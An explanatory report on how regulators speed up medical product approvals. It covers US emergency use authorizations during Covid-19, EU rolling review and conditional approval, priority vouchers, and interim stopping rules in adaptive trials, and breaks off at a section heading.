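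The FDA's pharmacologists had meanwhile found a flaw in the original argument. Earlier papers had noted that the drugs build up in the lungs and compared that high concentration with the one that worked in a dish. But the dish concentration was measured in the fluid around the cells, so it should have been compared with the concentration of free drug in the fluid around a patient's lung cells. At the authorized dose, that concentration was far too low to stop the virus, and a high enough dose would have been toxic. The FDA had relied on these papers, among others, in March, so a more careful review might have caught the flaw then.

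Trump had repeatedly promoted the drugs, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). The FDA would have had trouble defending the decision on the evidence whatever its motive, because almost any drug with a promising laboratory result and encouraging results in a few patients could have met the same standard.

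The evidence for convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich liquid from the blood of recovered patients, came from far more patients. The FDA authorized it on 23 August 2020, using data the Mayo Clinic had collected from hospitals across the country. Patients who received plasma with more antibodies did better than those who received plasma with fewer, and patients treated early did better than those treated late. But without an untreated group, nobody could tell whether plasma improved survival overall, as the Los Angeles Times' *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on virus* (2020) pointed out. Patients treated early may also differ in other ways from those treated late.

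The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, made the evidence sound stronger than it was. At a press conference, he said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 people sick with Covid-19. According to BioPharma Dive, this figure was not in the FDA's authorization memo and the Mayo study did not support it. Hahn had confused a relative reduction with an absolute one. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise die, cutting deaths by 35 percent saves three or four people. Scientists using the Mayo data put the number at 3.2 in 100, according to CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that covers infectious diseases. Hahn called the criticism "entirely justified" the next day.

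Even 3.2 was too high for hospital patients in general. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports the results of a British trial that had been randomly assigning patients to plasma or usual care since May. Within 28 days, 1,399 of 5,795 patients given plasma had died, against 1,408 of 5,763 given usual care, or 24 percent in each group. The margin of error ran from a 7 percent reduction in the death rate to a 7 percent increase, which rules out anything close to the 35 percent that Hahn had claimed. *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19*, which pooled 33 randomized trials with 16,477 patients, did not find fewer deaths with plasma either.

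The FDA narrowed the authorization in February 2021 instead of revoking it. It then covered only plasma with high antibody levels, for hospital patients early in the disease or with impaired immunity, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *FDA Updates Emergency Use Authorization for COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma*. In December 2024 the FDA licensed plasma for people whose immune systems are weakened by disease or treatment. So plasma had a use, but for a much smaller group of patients than the FDA had authorized it for four years earlier. A randomized trial from the start would have been the best way to find out which patients it helped.

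### Tests held back and tests let through

The FDA made opposite mistakes with two kinds of test. Before the pandemic, American hospital laboratories often developed their own tests, generally without needing the agency's permission. Once the emergency declaration for Covid-19 tests took effect on 4 February 2020, the agency expected laboratories to get an EUA first, which added a step to a process that the EUA was meant to speed up.

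That day the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many state laboratories soon found that a component of the CDC's kit gave unreliable results. The fault was the CDC's, but the FDA's rules made the country depend on the kit, because there was no authorized substitute and other laboratories that could have run their own tests were still waiting for permission. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start using tests they had validated themselves while they prepared their applications. In the 25 days before that, the country could test very few people while the virus was spreading.

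By contrast, the agency was too lenient in March with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. From 16 March, companies could sell them without FDA review if they notified the agency, included certain warnings and said they had validated the tests. More than 100 reached the market, many of them inaccurate. By 4 May the FDA had authorized 12 antibody tests. That day it told companies to apply for authorization within ten business days. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, later acknowledged that the March policy had been flawed.

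Small error rates matter a great deal for such tests when few people have had the disease. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had Covid-19, and that a test detects 90 percent of them but gives a false positive for 5 percent of the others. It will produce 45 correct positive results and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the positives will be wrong. Some people may take fewer precautions because of a false positive.

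The FDA could reasonably be more lenient with virus tests from experienced laboratories than with antibody tests from unknown companies. The laboratories already worked under federal quality rules, and doctors urgently needed to know who was infected. Antibody tests were much less urgent, so a few weeks of review would have done little harm.

### A drug that stopped working

The FDA authorized bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody from Eli Lilly, on 9 November 2020 for patients outside hospital who were at high risk of severe illness. Unlike plasma, it had been tested in a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, though a small one with 465 participants. Among high-risk participants, 3 percent of those treated went to hospital or an emergency room, compared with 10 percent of those on placebo.

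The drug works by attaching to one part of the spike protein, and new variants of the virus had changes there. The share of sequenced American viruses that could resist it rose from about 5 percent in mid-January 2021 to about 20 percent in mid-March. On 16 April, 158 days after authorizing the drug, the FDA revoked permission to use it alone.

This reversal differed from hydroxychloroquine's. The evidence for bamlanivimab was reasonable in November, and a longer trial would not have helped because it would have tested the drug mostly against the older virus. Laboratories protected patients by continuing to sequence the virus and check the drug against new variants. In December 2024 the FDA revoked authorizations for four more antibody drugs, according to *FDA Revokes EUAs for Four Monoclonal Antibody Products* (2024), more than a year after resistant variants had led it to stop allowing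 doctors to use them.

### How monitoring found rare harms

Johnson & Johnson also tested its vaccine in a large randomized trial of nearly 44,000 people, half of whom received it. The vaccine is a single injection of a harmless virus that carries the gene for the spike protein. The FDA authorized it on 27 February 2021.

On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause. They had received reports of six women aged 18 to 48 with blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, or fewer than one reported case per million doses.

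Six cases stood out because the combination is so unusual, and because European regulators had just linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses the same general method. The reports came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, to which doctors, companies and the public can report any health problem after vaccination. A report does not prove that the vaccine caused the problem, and most common illnesses after vaccination are coincidences. To detect an increase in a common condition such as heart attacks, investigators would have needed far more cases and a comparison with unvaccinated people.

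The pause gave the agencies time to look for more cases and to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common clot treatment that could make them worse. When the agencies lifted the pause on 23 April, they knew of 15 cases. In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different one. It revoked the authorization in June 2023 at the company's request.

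The trial was unlikely to reveal this risk. If a reaction affects a share *p* of people and a trial vaccinates *n* of them, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The FDA counted about 3.2 cases per million doses, so a trial that vaccinated 22,000 people had about a 7 percent chance of having even one case. For a 95 percent chance, the company would have had to vaccinate roughly 930,000 people and give a placebo to the same number.

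In 2020, a vaccinated man in the trial developed a clot in the brain with low platelets, and the company paused the trial to investigate. Researchers could not tell from a single patient whether the vaccine was responsible. They began to understand the case only after several more people had fallen ill in the same way.

The mRNA vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna turned out to cause a different rare problem, myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. It mostly affects teenage boys and young men in the days after the second dose, and most recover quickly. Many young people became eligible only in the spring of 2021. The FDA added a warning on 25 June that year but kept the authorizations because it judged that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

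US surveillance later found about 71 myocarditis cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among boys aged 12 to 15, and about 106 among those aged 16 and 17. Pfizer's trial in 12- to 15-year-olds had vaccinated about 1,130 children, roughly half of them boys. At the later rate, the expected number of cases among those boys was 0.04. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, a trial would have needed about 42,000 vaccinated boys. With an equal number of girls and a placebo group of the same size as the vaccinated group, it would have needed around 170,000 children.

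Ordinary approval would probably have missed both harms too. The clots usually appeared within about two weeks and the myocarditis within days, so the six months of follow-up required for a full licence would not have revealed them in trials of the same size. An emergency authorization makes it more important to look for such harms, because millions of people can receive the product within weeks. By the time of the pause, about 300 times as many people had received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine outside the trial as in it.

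### How long emergency permission lasts

The FDA revoked the authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025, according to its notice *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025). Pfizer's had lasted four years and eight months, Moderna's a week less, and Novavax's just over three years. By then they mattered less. The FDA had fully approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, 255 days after authorizing it, and later extended the approval to younger people, so Pfizer's EUA covered only children from six months to 11 years old.

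In revoking the EUAs, the FDA said that approved vaccines now existed for some of the people they covered and that widespread immunity had made severe Covid-19 less common. It did not cite safety as a reason. Its legal basis was "other circumstances", the broadest of the three grounds for revocation.

Pfizer objected that parents and doctors might suspect an undisclosed safety problem, that a single manufacturer would be left to supply the youngest children, and that families would lose an option with a lower dose of mRNA. In a memo on the decision, the FDA replied that there was no evidence of a coming shortage and no data showing that the lower dose was better. It accepted that children under five would have only one approved vaccine.

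The replacement was also narrower than that exchange suggests. The FDA had approved the remaining COVID vaccine for young children only if they had at least one condition that put them at high risk, while Pfizer's EUA had no such limit. This left healthy children under five with no COVID vaccine that the FDA had authorized or approved for them. Politics can affect the end of an emergency authorization as well as its beginning. When HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced the change, he said that the authorizations had once served "to justify broad mandates" (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines with restrictions on their use*).

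Other Covid-19 authorizations are still in force. In June 2026 Kennedy decided that the emergency no longer justified them. Those for tests, masks and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA, whose *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page gives 29 June 2027 as the end date for drugs. By then the declaration for drugs will have lasted more than seven years. Kennedy said the decision would reassure the public that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted", according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

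Emergency use authorizations can last for years. In July 2026 the FDA still listed tests for H7N9 bird flu and MERS first authorized in 2013, along with Ebola tests from 2014 and Zika tests from 2016. Some manufacturers later get ordinary marketing authorization, as the maker of one Zika antibody test did in 2019. But a company has little reason to pay for full studies of a test it can already supply and few people buy.

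Until 2013, a declaration expired by law after a year unless the HHS Secretary renewed it. Now it lasts until the Secretary ends it or a change in the product's approval status makes it unnecessary. Once an authorization is more than a year old, the government must instead tell the company in writing what is preventing full approval and what each side should do about it.

A declaration can remain in force after the emergency ends. In March 2023, two months before the general Covid-19 public health emergency ended, HHS amended its original finding to include a "significant potential" for an emergency. HHS's *COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2023) confirmed that the declarations would continue until the Secretary found that the legal conditions for ending them had been met. This avoided a sudden loss of useful products, but it also left HHS with no deadline for deciding whether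 to end the declarations.

### What separated the decisions that held

These are the best-known cases among hundreds of authorizations, most of them for tests and devices, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. But their differences suggest what affected whether a decision held up.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Laboratory work and small studies without random assignment | Revoked after 79 days because it was unlikely to work |
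| Convalescent plasma | Many patients, but no untreated group | Narrowed within six months |
| Antibody tests | Companies' own checks, without FDA review | Review required after 49 days |
| Bamlanivimab | Small randomized trial | Revoked after 158 days because the virus had changed |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Large randomized trial | Restricted after 14 months because of rare clots |
| Pfizer and Moderna vaccines | Large randomized trials | Warning added for myocarditis, full approval later |

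The clearest difference between the decisions that held up and those that did not is random assignment. When the FDA had a randomized trial, later evidence did not overturn its conclusion that the product had worked against the virus then circulating, but it had to withdraw or narrow the authorizations it granted without one. The number of patients mattered much less, since the plasma data covered tens of thousands of people and still could not show whether the treatment helped.

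The FDA also published its vaccine standard before it saw the results, and had outside advisers examine the applications in open meetings. It did neither for hydroxychloroquine or plasma. A published number makes it harder for officials to lower the standard under pressure, as the dispute before the election showed. How much this affected the outcome is unclear, because vaccines with 95 percent efficacy would have passed almost any reasonable test. The standard would have mattered more if the first vaccine had been 40 percent effective.

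The FDA had good evidence when it authorized bamlanivimab and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but new variants later resisted bamlanivimab, and the vaccine was found to cause clots. To handle these problems, the FDA depended on monitoring and on its power to change a decision quickly. A reversal under these conditions can mean that the system is working. The hydroxychloroquine decision was poor, but results from trials already under way elsewhere helped the FDA correct it within three months.

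Revocation can stop doctors from giving a product to new patients, and a patient on a course of tablets can stop taking them, but nobody can take back an injection. Even a quick revocation therefore helps less when many people have received the product before its problems appear.

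## How do rolling review and conditional approval save time?

The European Commission authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 21 December 2020, ten days after the FDA. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, had started a rolling review in early October, before the main trial had any results. On the EMA's advice, the Commission granted a conditional approval rather than a US-style emergency authorization. The conditional approval let BioNTech supply some of the evidence while people were already using the vaccine.

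### The European review, step by step

Normally a company sends the EMA all its data at the start. Two teams from different national regulators assess the data separately, as *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes. Other national regulators comment, and the EMA's committee for human medicines combines the reports and sends the company questions in up to three rounds. The regulators may take up to 210 days, or 150 if they agree to speed up the assessment, not counting the time the company takes to answer.

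When the EMA opened its rolling review of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, it warned that it could not yet reach a conclusion because much of the evidence was still to come. The dates in the table are from the EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021). Comirnaty is the vaccine's brand name.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 July | The EMA's pandemic task force confirms that the vaccine qualifies for a rolling review |
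| 5 October | BioNTech submits its laboratory and animal studies |
| 6 October | The first round begins |
| 22–29 October | The assessors circulate a report, update it and discuss it with the task force |
| 6 November | The committee adopts an interim opinion, and BioNTech submits its manufacturing data |
| 7 November | The second round begins |
| 19–26 November | The assessors circulate a report, consult specialists in biological medicines and draw up questions |
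| 30 November | The committee adopts another interim opinion, and BioNTech submits its formal application |
| 16–18 December | Both teams report on the whole application, and the EMA's safety committee gives its advice |
| 21 December | The committee recommends approval, and the Commission grants it the same day |

Each round was a small version of the ordinary procedure, with a report, a discussion and an opinion. Each interim opinion covered only the data in its batch. The law firm Allen & Overy had expected cycles of around two weeks, but these two rounds took 31 and 23 days. Inspectors worked alongside the assessors, checking two American manufacturing and testing sites remotely between 20 November and 2 December.

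The rolling review rounds covered material that was ready early, including the animal studies and much of the manufacturing data. The trial did not reach its final count of 170 cases until 14 November, so the assessors must have done most of their work on the efficacy results in the last few weeks. BioNTech also sent extra data during the rounds, and the assessors may have seen some clinical results before the formal application. By then they had already reviewed the earlier material and could concentrate on whether the vaccine worked.

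### How much time it saved

The EMA's committee reached its opinion 21 days after the formal application but 76 days after the rolling review began. Comparisons between countries depend heavily on which start date they use. *A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* lists review times for the same vaccine, some of which appear below.

| Regulator | Submission | Decision | Days |
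|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 September | 9 December | 90 |
| Britain | 1 October | 2 December | 62 |
| Switzerland | 16 October | 19 December | 64 |
| United States | 20 November | 11 December | 21 |
| European Union | 30 November | 21 December | 21 |
| Singapore | 4 December | 14 December | 10 |

The Canadian, British and Swiss figures start before the trial had any efficacy results, while the other three start after its final efficacy analysis, so Singapore was not really nine times as fast as Canada. The EU took longer than Britain or Switzerland when its review is counted from the first batch of data.

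The two European rounds lasted 54 days in total. If the EMA had waited until 30 November to open any of the data, and had then spent just as long on each part in turn, it would have given its opinion in mid-February 2021. Rolling review probably saved less than 54 days, because different specialists could have read the animal studies and the manufacturing data at the same time.

Rolling review explains only part of the gap between 76 days and the usual maximum of 210. Starting early lets assessors do some of the work sooner but doesn't reduce it, so they must also have worked faster or put the vaccine ahead of other products. Even without a pandemic, the EMA took about six months instead of twelve to assess an Ebola vaccine in 2019, according to *Development of Pandemic Vaccines*. *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* says rolling review let regulators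 examine Covid-19 evidence thoroughly before the applications arrived. That seems right, but regulators changed so much at once in 2020 that nobody can isolate the effect of rolling review.

A rolling review cannot end before the decisive result arrives, however early it starts. How much time it saves depends on how much of the other evidence is ready by then and will still apply to the final product. The same would be true of AI models.

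### The American versions

The FDA's version, rolling submission, commits the agency to less. A company whose drug has fast track status, for example, can submit sections of its application as it finishes them. The FDA can start reading them immediately but does not have to, and its official deadline runs from the day the application is complete. The FDA issues no interim opinions, so the company may not know whether the review has started.

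Real-Time Oncology Review, which the FDA began in 2018 for cancer drugs, is closer to a true rolling review. The company sends the main trial results and key data tables soon after the trial data are final, before it assembles the full application. Reviewers can start with the evidence that matters most, whereas the EMA had to begin with the vaccine's animal studies because the trial was still running.

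The FDA prefers drugs with strong early results and simple trial designs for real-time review, and such drugs would probably get through any review quickly. Many also qualify for other kinds of faster review. Two recent cancer drugs, zongertinib and a combination containing Tecvayli, also had priority review and one of the FDA's new priority vouchers, so it is hard to tell from their approval times what real-time review achieved.

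### What conditional approval allows

A conditional marketing authorization is a full EU licence with homework attached. The product must be for a serious or life-threatening disease, a rare disease or a public health emergency. The EMA's committee also has to find that:

- the benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far
- the company will probably be able to supply the missing data
- the product meets an unmet medical need
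- the benefit of having the product now outweighs the risk of not having all the data.

The last test is the main difference from an ordinary licence. It requires the regulator to consider the harm of waiting, as the FDA does for an EUA, but the EUA standard of "may be effective" would not be enough for conditional approval. For the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the committee already had the full trial result, which showed 95 percent efficacy.

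Most of the missing evidence concerned manufacturing. BioNTech used a different process for the commercial doses than for the trial doses. The commercial batches contained somewhat more broken or altered mRNA, which cells might in theory use to make unintended proteins. The EMA thought this unlikely to cause harm, because each dose held very little mRNA and the trial vaccine had contained the same kind of impurity. It was also not too worried about the slightly lower amount of intact mRNA, since doses from 10 to 30 micrograms had produced similar immune responses. Although these arguments were reasonable, the EMA still wanted the missing data.

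| What BioNTech owed | Due |
|---|---|
| Further tests showing that the manufacturing process was consistent | March 2021 |
| A fuller description of the active substance and the finished vaccine | July 2021 |
| Better quality controls and specifications | July 2021 |
| Details of how it made and checked one of the fats in the vaccine | July 2021 |
| The same details for another of the fats | July 2021 |
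| The final report of the main trial | December 2023 |

Several of the manufacturing items also had earlier dates for interim reports. Separately, companies had to send monthly safety reports on their Covid-19 vaccines, according to the EMA (2020).

BioNTech could complete the manufacturing work whether or not people were receiving the vaccine. Completing the trial was harder, because the EMA wanted two years of data from a study with a placebo group and most participants left the blinded comparison within months. The EMA's committee seems to have expected this, since it asked for the study to continue "as long as possible". A regulator that relies on later evidence needs to check that approval will not make that evidence impossible to collect.

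A conditional authorization lasts for one year. The company can renew it annually or exchange it for a standard authorization once it has supplied the required data, but it can lose the authorization if it fails to supply them, as *Overview of COVID-19 vaccines licensed in the EU* explains. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had an annual renewal in 2021 and received a standard authorization in October 2022, more than a year before the final trial report was due. The EMA already had the manufacturing data and a great deal of evidence from everyday use.

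Annual renewal gives the regulator a fixed date to review the evidence again, which an EUA lacks. But renewal can become a formality, and when a study is late, a regulator may be reluctant to withdraw a medicine that patients depend on.

### Whether companies finish the studies they owe

The record is worse for ordinary drugs, which get less attention than Covid-19 vaccines. Moore and Furberg (2014) studied the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that, by 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 postmarketing commitments (31 percent). Some of these drugs had gone through standard review, after which the FDA also often asks for further studies.

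The FDA usually responds to such figures by saying that an unfinished study is not necessarily late. Some studies are designed to take longer than five years, and the agency lists most open studies as on schedule. This is fair, but a schedule can be too generous, and a company may be able to negotiate a later date.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval, the closest American equivalent to conditional approval. For 104 of them, the company had not completed the trials meant to confirm the drug's benefit. Thirty-five of those applications, about one in eight of all those examined, had at least one trial past its original completion date. That is much better than the 2008 figures suggest, but many patients were still taking drugs whose benefit should already have been confirmed or refuted.

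A completed study may not show that a drug benefits patients. Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit, such as longer survival or better quality of life, for 20 of the 46. The FDA had given regular approval to 29, in some cases based on another stand-in measure.

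The EMA's own review of conditional approval was more encouraging. Of 30 products authorized this way between 2006 and 2016, 11 had moved to a standard authorization, after four years on average. Seventeen were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn the other two for commercial reasons. The EU had not revoked any for safety or missing data. Supporters can take the lack of revocations as evidence that the EMA chose products well, while critics can reply that companies may not worry much about revocation when the EU hasn't used it.

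Incentives are a large part of the problem. Before approval, a company must finish its trial to sell the drug. Afterwards, it earns money while the trial continues, and a bad result could end those sales. Recruitment also becomes harder because patients can get the drug without risking a placebo.

A drug may keep its accelerated approval for years even after a trial clearly fails to show a benefit. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the company contested the proposal. Makena lost its approval in April 2023.

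Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval. The first change is probably the most useful, because the FDA can impose the requirement while the company still needs its approval.

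### The FDA's two-month reviews

The FDA's national priority vouchers are a more extreme attempt to shorten review without changing the standard of evidence. Besides the target of one to two months, they offer rolling review and more contact with FDA staff. According to the agency's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page, the drugs must meet the same legal requirements as any other.

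The target leaves out some of the work, because companies must send manufacturing data and proposed labels at least 60 days before the last part of the application. For this reason, Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals. Can it deliver?* estimated that reviews would take 120 to 150 days, including possible extensions. That would be only one or two months faster than a six-month priority review.

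Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill Foundayo shows how the length of a review depends on when counting starts. The FDA (2026) announced that it approved the drug on 1 April 2026, 50 days after filing and 294 days before the deadline of 20 January 2027. Since a standard review of a new type of drug ends twelve months after submission, the complete application probably arrived around 20 January 2026, 71 days before approval. If Lilly sent the manufacturing data 60 days earlier, as requested under the programme, the FDA had some of the material for about 130 days, which is within Brookings' range and still very fast.

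By mid-January the FDA had delayed its decisions on four other drugs, according to Reuters (2026). Reviewers of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield wanted to look into a death and other serious reactions. Reviewers of Disc Medicine's bitopertin, which treats a blood disorder that makes sunlight painful, questioned whether time spent in the sun without pain was a sound measure of benefit. The FDA later declined to approve bitopertin.

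*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reported that 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than expected. It is hard to know how much the vouchers contributed, because FDA staff deliberately picked some early candidates that they could review quickly, and at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited or special programme, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group that opposes the vouchers. One cancer drug, Bizengri, received its voucher on 5 May and its approval three days later, so the FDA must have done nearly all the work beforehand.

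McGovern, citing Reuters, also wrote that the FDA had shelved the programme and had awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The health department insists that the pilot is continuing. Career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. Makary had set up the programme without a law or formal regulations, which made it easy to start and to drop. Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer at the FDA, had predicted in January that a programme created by press release would end the same way (Associated Press, 2026).

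The EU has chosen the slower route of changing the law. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a reform of its pharmaceutical rules that would make phased review, much like the rolling review of 2020, available outside emergencies for medicines expected to offer an exceptional advance. The reform would also cut the standard assessment from 210 days to 180 and create a temporary emergency authorization for public health crises. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on the wider reform in December 2025.

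The emergency authorization would give the EMA an option it lacked in 2020. Critics complained that the agency was behind Britain and the United States, and it replied that its vaccines would be fully licensed (RAPS, 2020). The delay was short because the trial result was so clear. With weaker evidence, the committee might have had to choose between refusing a licence and stretching the criteria for one.

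### What speed costs the regulator

The most obvious drawback is the demand on staff time. For the Ebola vaccine, regulators had to review thousands of pages, inspect factories and handle possibly hundreds of questions and answers in about half the usual time. The FDA now has fewer people to do this work. About a fifth of its drug centre's staff left in the year to January 2026, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

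When a regulator rushes one product, others may wait. CSPI cited a news report that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time. Brookings considered delays to other drugs the main risk of the vouchers. The delayed drugs may matter more to patients than the rushed ones, especially if politics affects who gets a voucher. Ten of the 22 vouchers went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

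Rolling review also involves some repeated work. The EMA's assessors wrote and updated a report in each of the two rounds, then wrote two more reports and a joint one on the complete application. Later data can make an earlier report out of date, and if the product fails, much of the reading is wasted. The EMA spent eight months on a rolling review of a Covid-19 vaccine from the German company CureVac, which withdrew it in October 2021 after a large trial found an efficacy of only 48 percent. The extra work was worthwhile in a pandemic, when nobody could tell which vaccines would succeed, but it would be harder to justify for a minor improvement on an existing drug.

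A review can also be difficult to stop when it is a third of the way through and its target date is already public. Brookings roughly estimates, from the sale of older vouchers, that each month saved may be worth up to $35 million to a company. Lilly wanted the FDA to check within one week whether its application for Foundayo was complete, which normally takes up to 60 days, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved in the review told the Associated Press that staff had to keep the application moving although important chemistry data seemed to be missing. When reviewers pointed out the gaps, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

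Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS. Richard Pazdur, the agency's former drug chief, argued in remarks reported by Bloomberg Law that the FDA should aim for efficiency and look for steps it could really speed up. Rolling review fits that advice when it lets reviewers work during time they would otherwise spend waiting for a trial to finish. Setting a fixed two-month target goes against it, because reviewers may need a third month.

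Regulators can resist the pressure. FDA reviewers delayed several voucher drugs and turned one down, and the EMA's long review of CureVac's vaccine did not lead to approval. Both regulators could take more time or wait for better data. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the FDA's willingness to hold back a product was "a very good sign".

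## How do adaptive trials reach answers sooner without raising the error rate?

In an ordinary trial, researchers choose the number of participants in advance and compare the groups once, at the end. If the treatment works very well, they could have stopped months earlier and offered it to the comparison group. An adaptive trial lets researchers stop early, drop a dose or make other changes as results come in. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, issued a draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). Under the draft, a change counts as adaptive only if the researchers wrote it into the trial's plan before the trial began. ICH insists on this because researchers who check their results repeatedly are more likely to mistake luck for a real effect.

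### Why repeated looks mislead

A false positive in a trial is a finding that a treatment has an effect when it has none. Even when researchers assign people at random, one group will usually do slightly better by luck. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. If they test for a difference only once, a useless treatment therefore has a 5 percent chance of producing a significant result. Half of those results would make it look harmful, so the chance of wrongly concluding that it helps is 2.5 percent.

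If the researchers check the results five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14 percent, as Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969. With ten checks it is about 19 percent, and with 50 it is about 32 percent. Researchers who could keep collecting data and checking forever would eventually get a significant result even for a useless treatment.

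Five separate trials of a useless treatment would have a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive. Repeated looks at one trial carry less risk because each look includes all the earlier data, so a result that is unremarkable at the third look is unlikely to be extreme at the fourth. But the risk is still almost three times what the researchers intended, and a reader who saw only the final result couldn't tell that it was higher.

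### A budget for error

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the looks. If researchers require, at each of five looks, a result that chance alone would produce less than 1 percent of the time, the total risk of a false positive cannot exceed 5 percent. This is stricter than necessary, because each look includes the data from earlier ones. In the 1970s, statisticians developed more efficient limits, called stopping boundaries. The table compares two common sets for five equally spaced looks. A trial stops early only if the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance is below the figure shown.

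| Look | No correction | Pocock boundary | O'Brien-Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total risk of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary makes it nearly impossible to stop at the first look, when there is little data, but leaves the final test almost as easy to pass as in an ordinary trial. Researchers have to plan for only about 3 percent more participants than in an ordinary trial to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. If the treatment works as well as they hoped, the trial will often stop early and on average need about a quarter fewer participants. The Pocock boundary makes very early stopping easier but raises the maximum number of participants by about 20 percent.

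A later method lets researchers use up the 5 percent error allowance gradually as data accumulate. They fix in advance how fast they will use it, but not the exact dates of the looks, which helps when a committee can't meet on the planned day or cases arrive faster than expected. With a schedule similar to O'Brien-Fleming, they would use only about 0.6 of the five percentage points by the halfway mark.

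Researchers can also stop a trial for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to succeed. This doesn't use up any of the allowed false-positive rate, because giving up on a treatment cannot produce a false claim that it works. ICH recommends that futility rules be nonbinding, so that researchers can continue if, for example, the safety results look unusually good. If researchers relax the test for success because they expect to follow a futility rule, and then ignore the rule, the error rate is no longer controlled.

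Stopping early causes some problems that boundaries don't solve. A trial tends to stop when the treatment looks better than it is, so the estimated benefit will usually be too high unless researchers correct for this. A shorter trial also yields less evidence about side effects and about groups such as older patients. ICH therefore expects a minimum number of participants or length of follow-up before any trial stops early, and it gives preventive vaccines as an example.

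### Pfizer's planned looks

Pfizer's original protocol allowed four interim analyses and a final one. At each, the company would calculate the probability, given the cases so far, that the vaccine's efficacy exceeded 30 percent. To declare success, it needed a probability above 99.5 percent at an interim analysis or above 98.6 percent at the final one. Pfizer chose these thresholds to keep the total chance of wrongly declaring success across all analyses to 2.5 percent. Each threshold limited how many of the cases could be in the vaccine group.

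| Total cases | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Lowest efficacy that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (later dropped) | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 35 | 59% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52% |

Pfizer and BioNTech dropped the 32-case analysis in late October 2020, after talks with the FDA. A Pfizer executive told the news site STAT that the companies had left swabs untested in storage during the talks. When the laboratory resumed testing, there were already 94 cases, so the first analysis came well after the planned 62. Four of the cases were in the vaccine group, far below the limit.

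Cancelling an interim analysis cannot raise the false positive rate, because it removes a chance to declare success. The companies could have timed the change to their advantage if they had known which group was doing better, but they did not know, and an independent committee carried out the analysis. Even so, a late change can damage public trust when it is statistically harmless. The companies announced the result on 9 November, six days after the presidential election, and President Trump accused the FDA of holding back the news.

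The interim analysis hardly sped up authorization, because the trial soon reached its final target of 164 cases and Pfizer still had to complete the safety follow-up. Early analyses would have saved more time in a slower epidemic, where 62 cases could have been enough to show that a vaccine this effective worked.

### Testing several drugs against one control group

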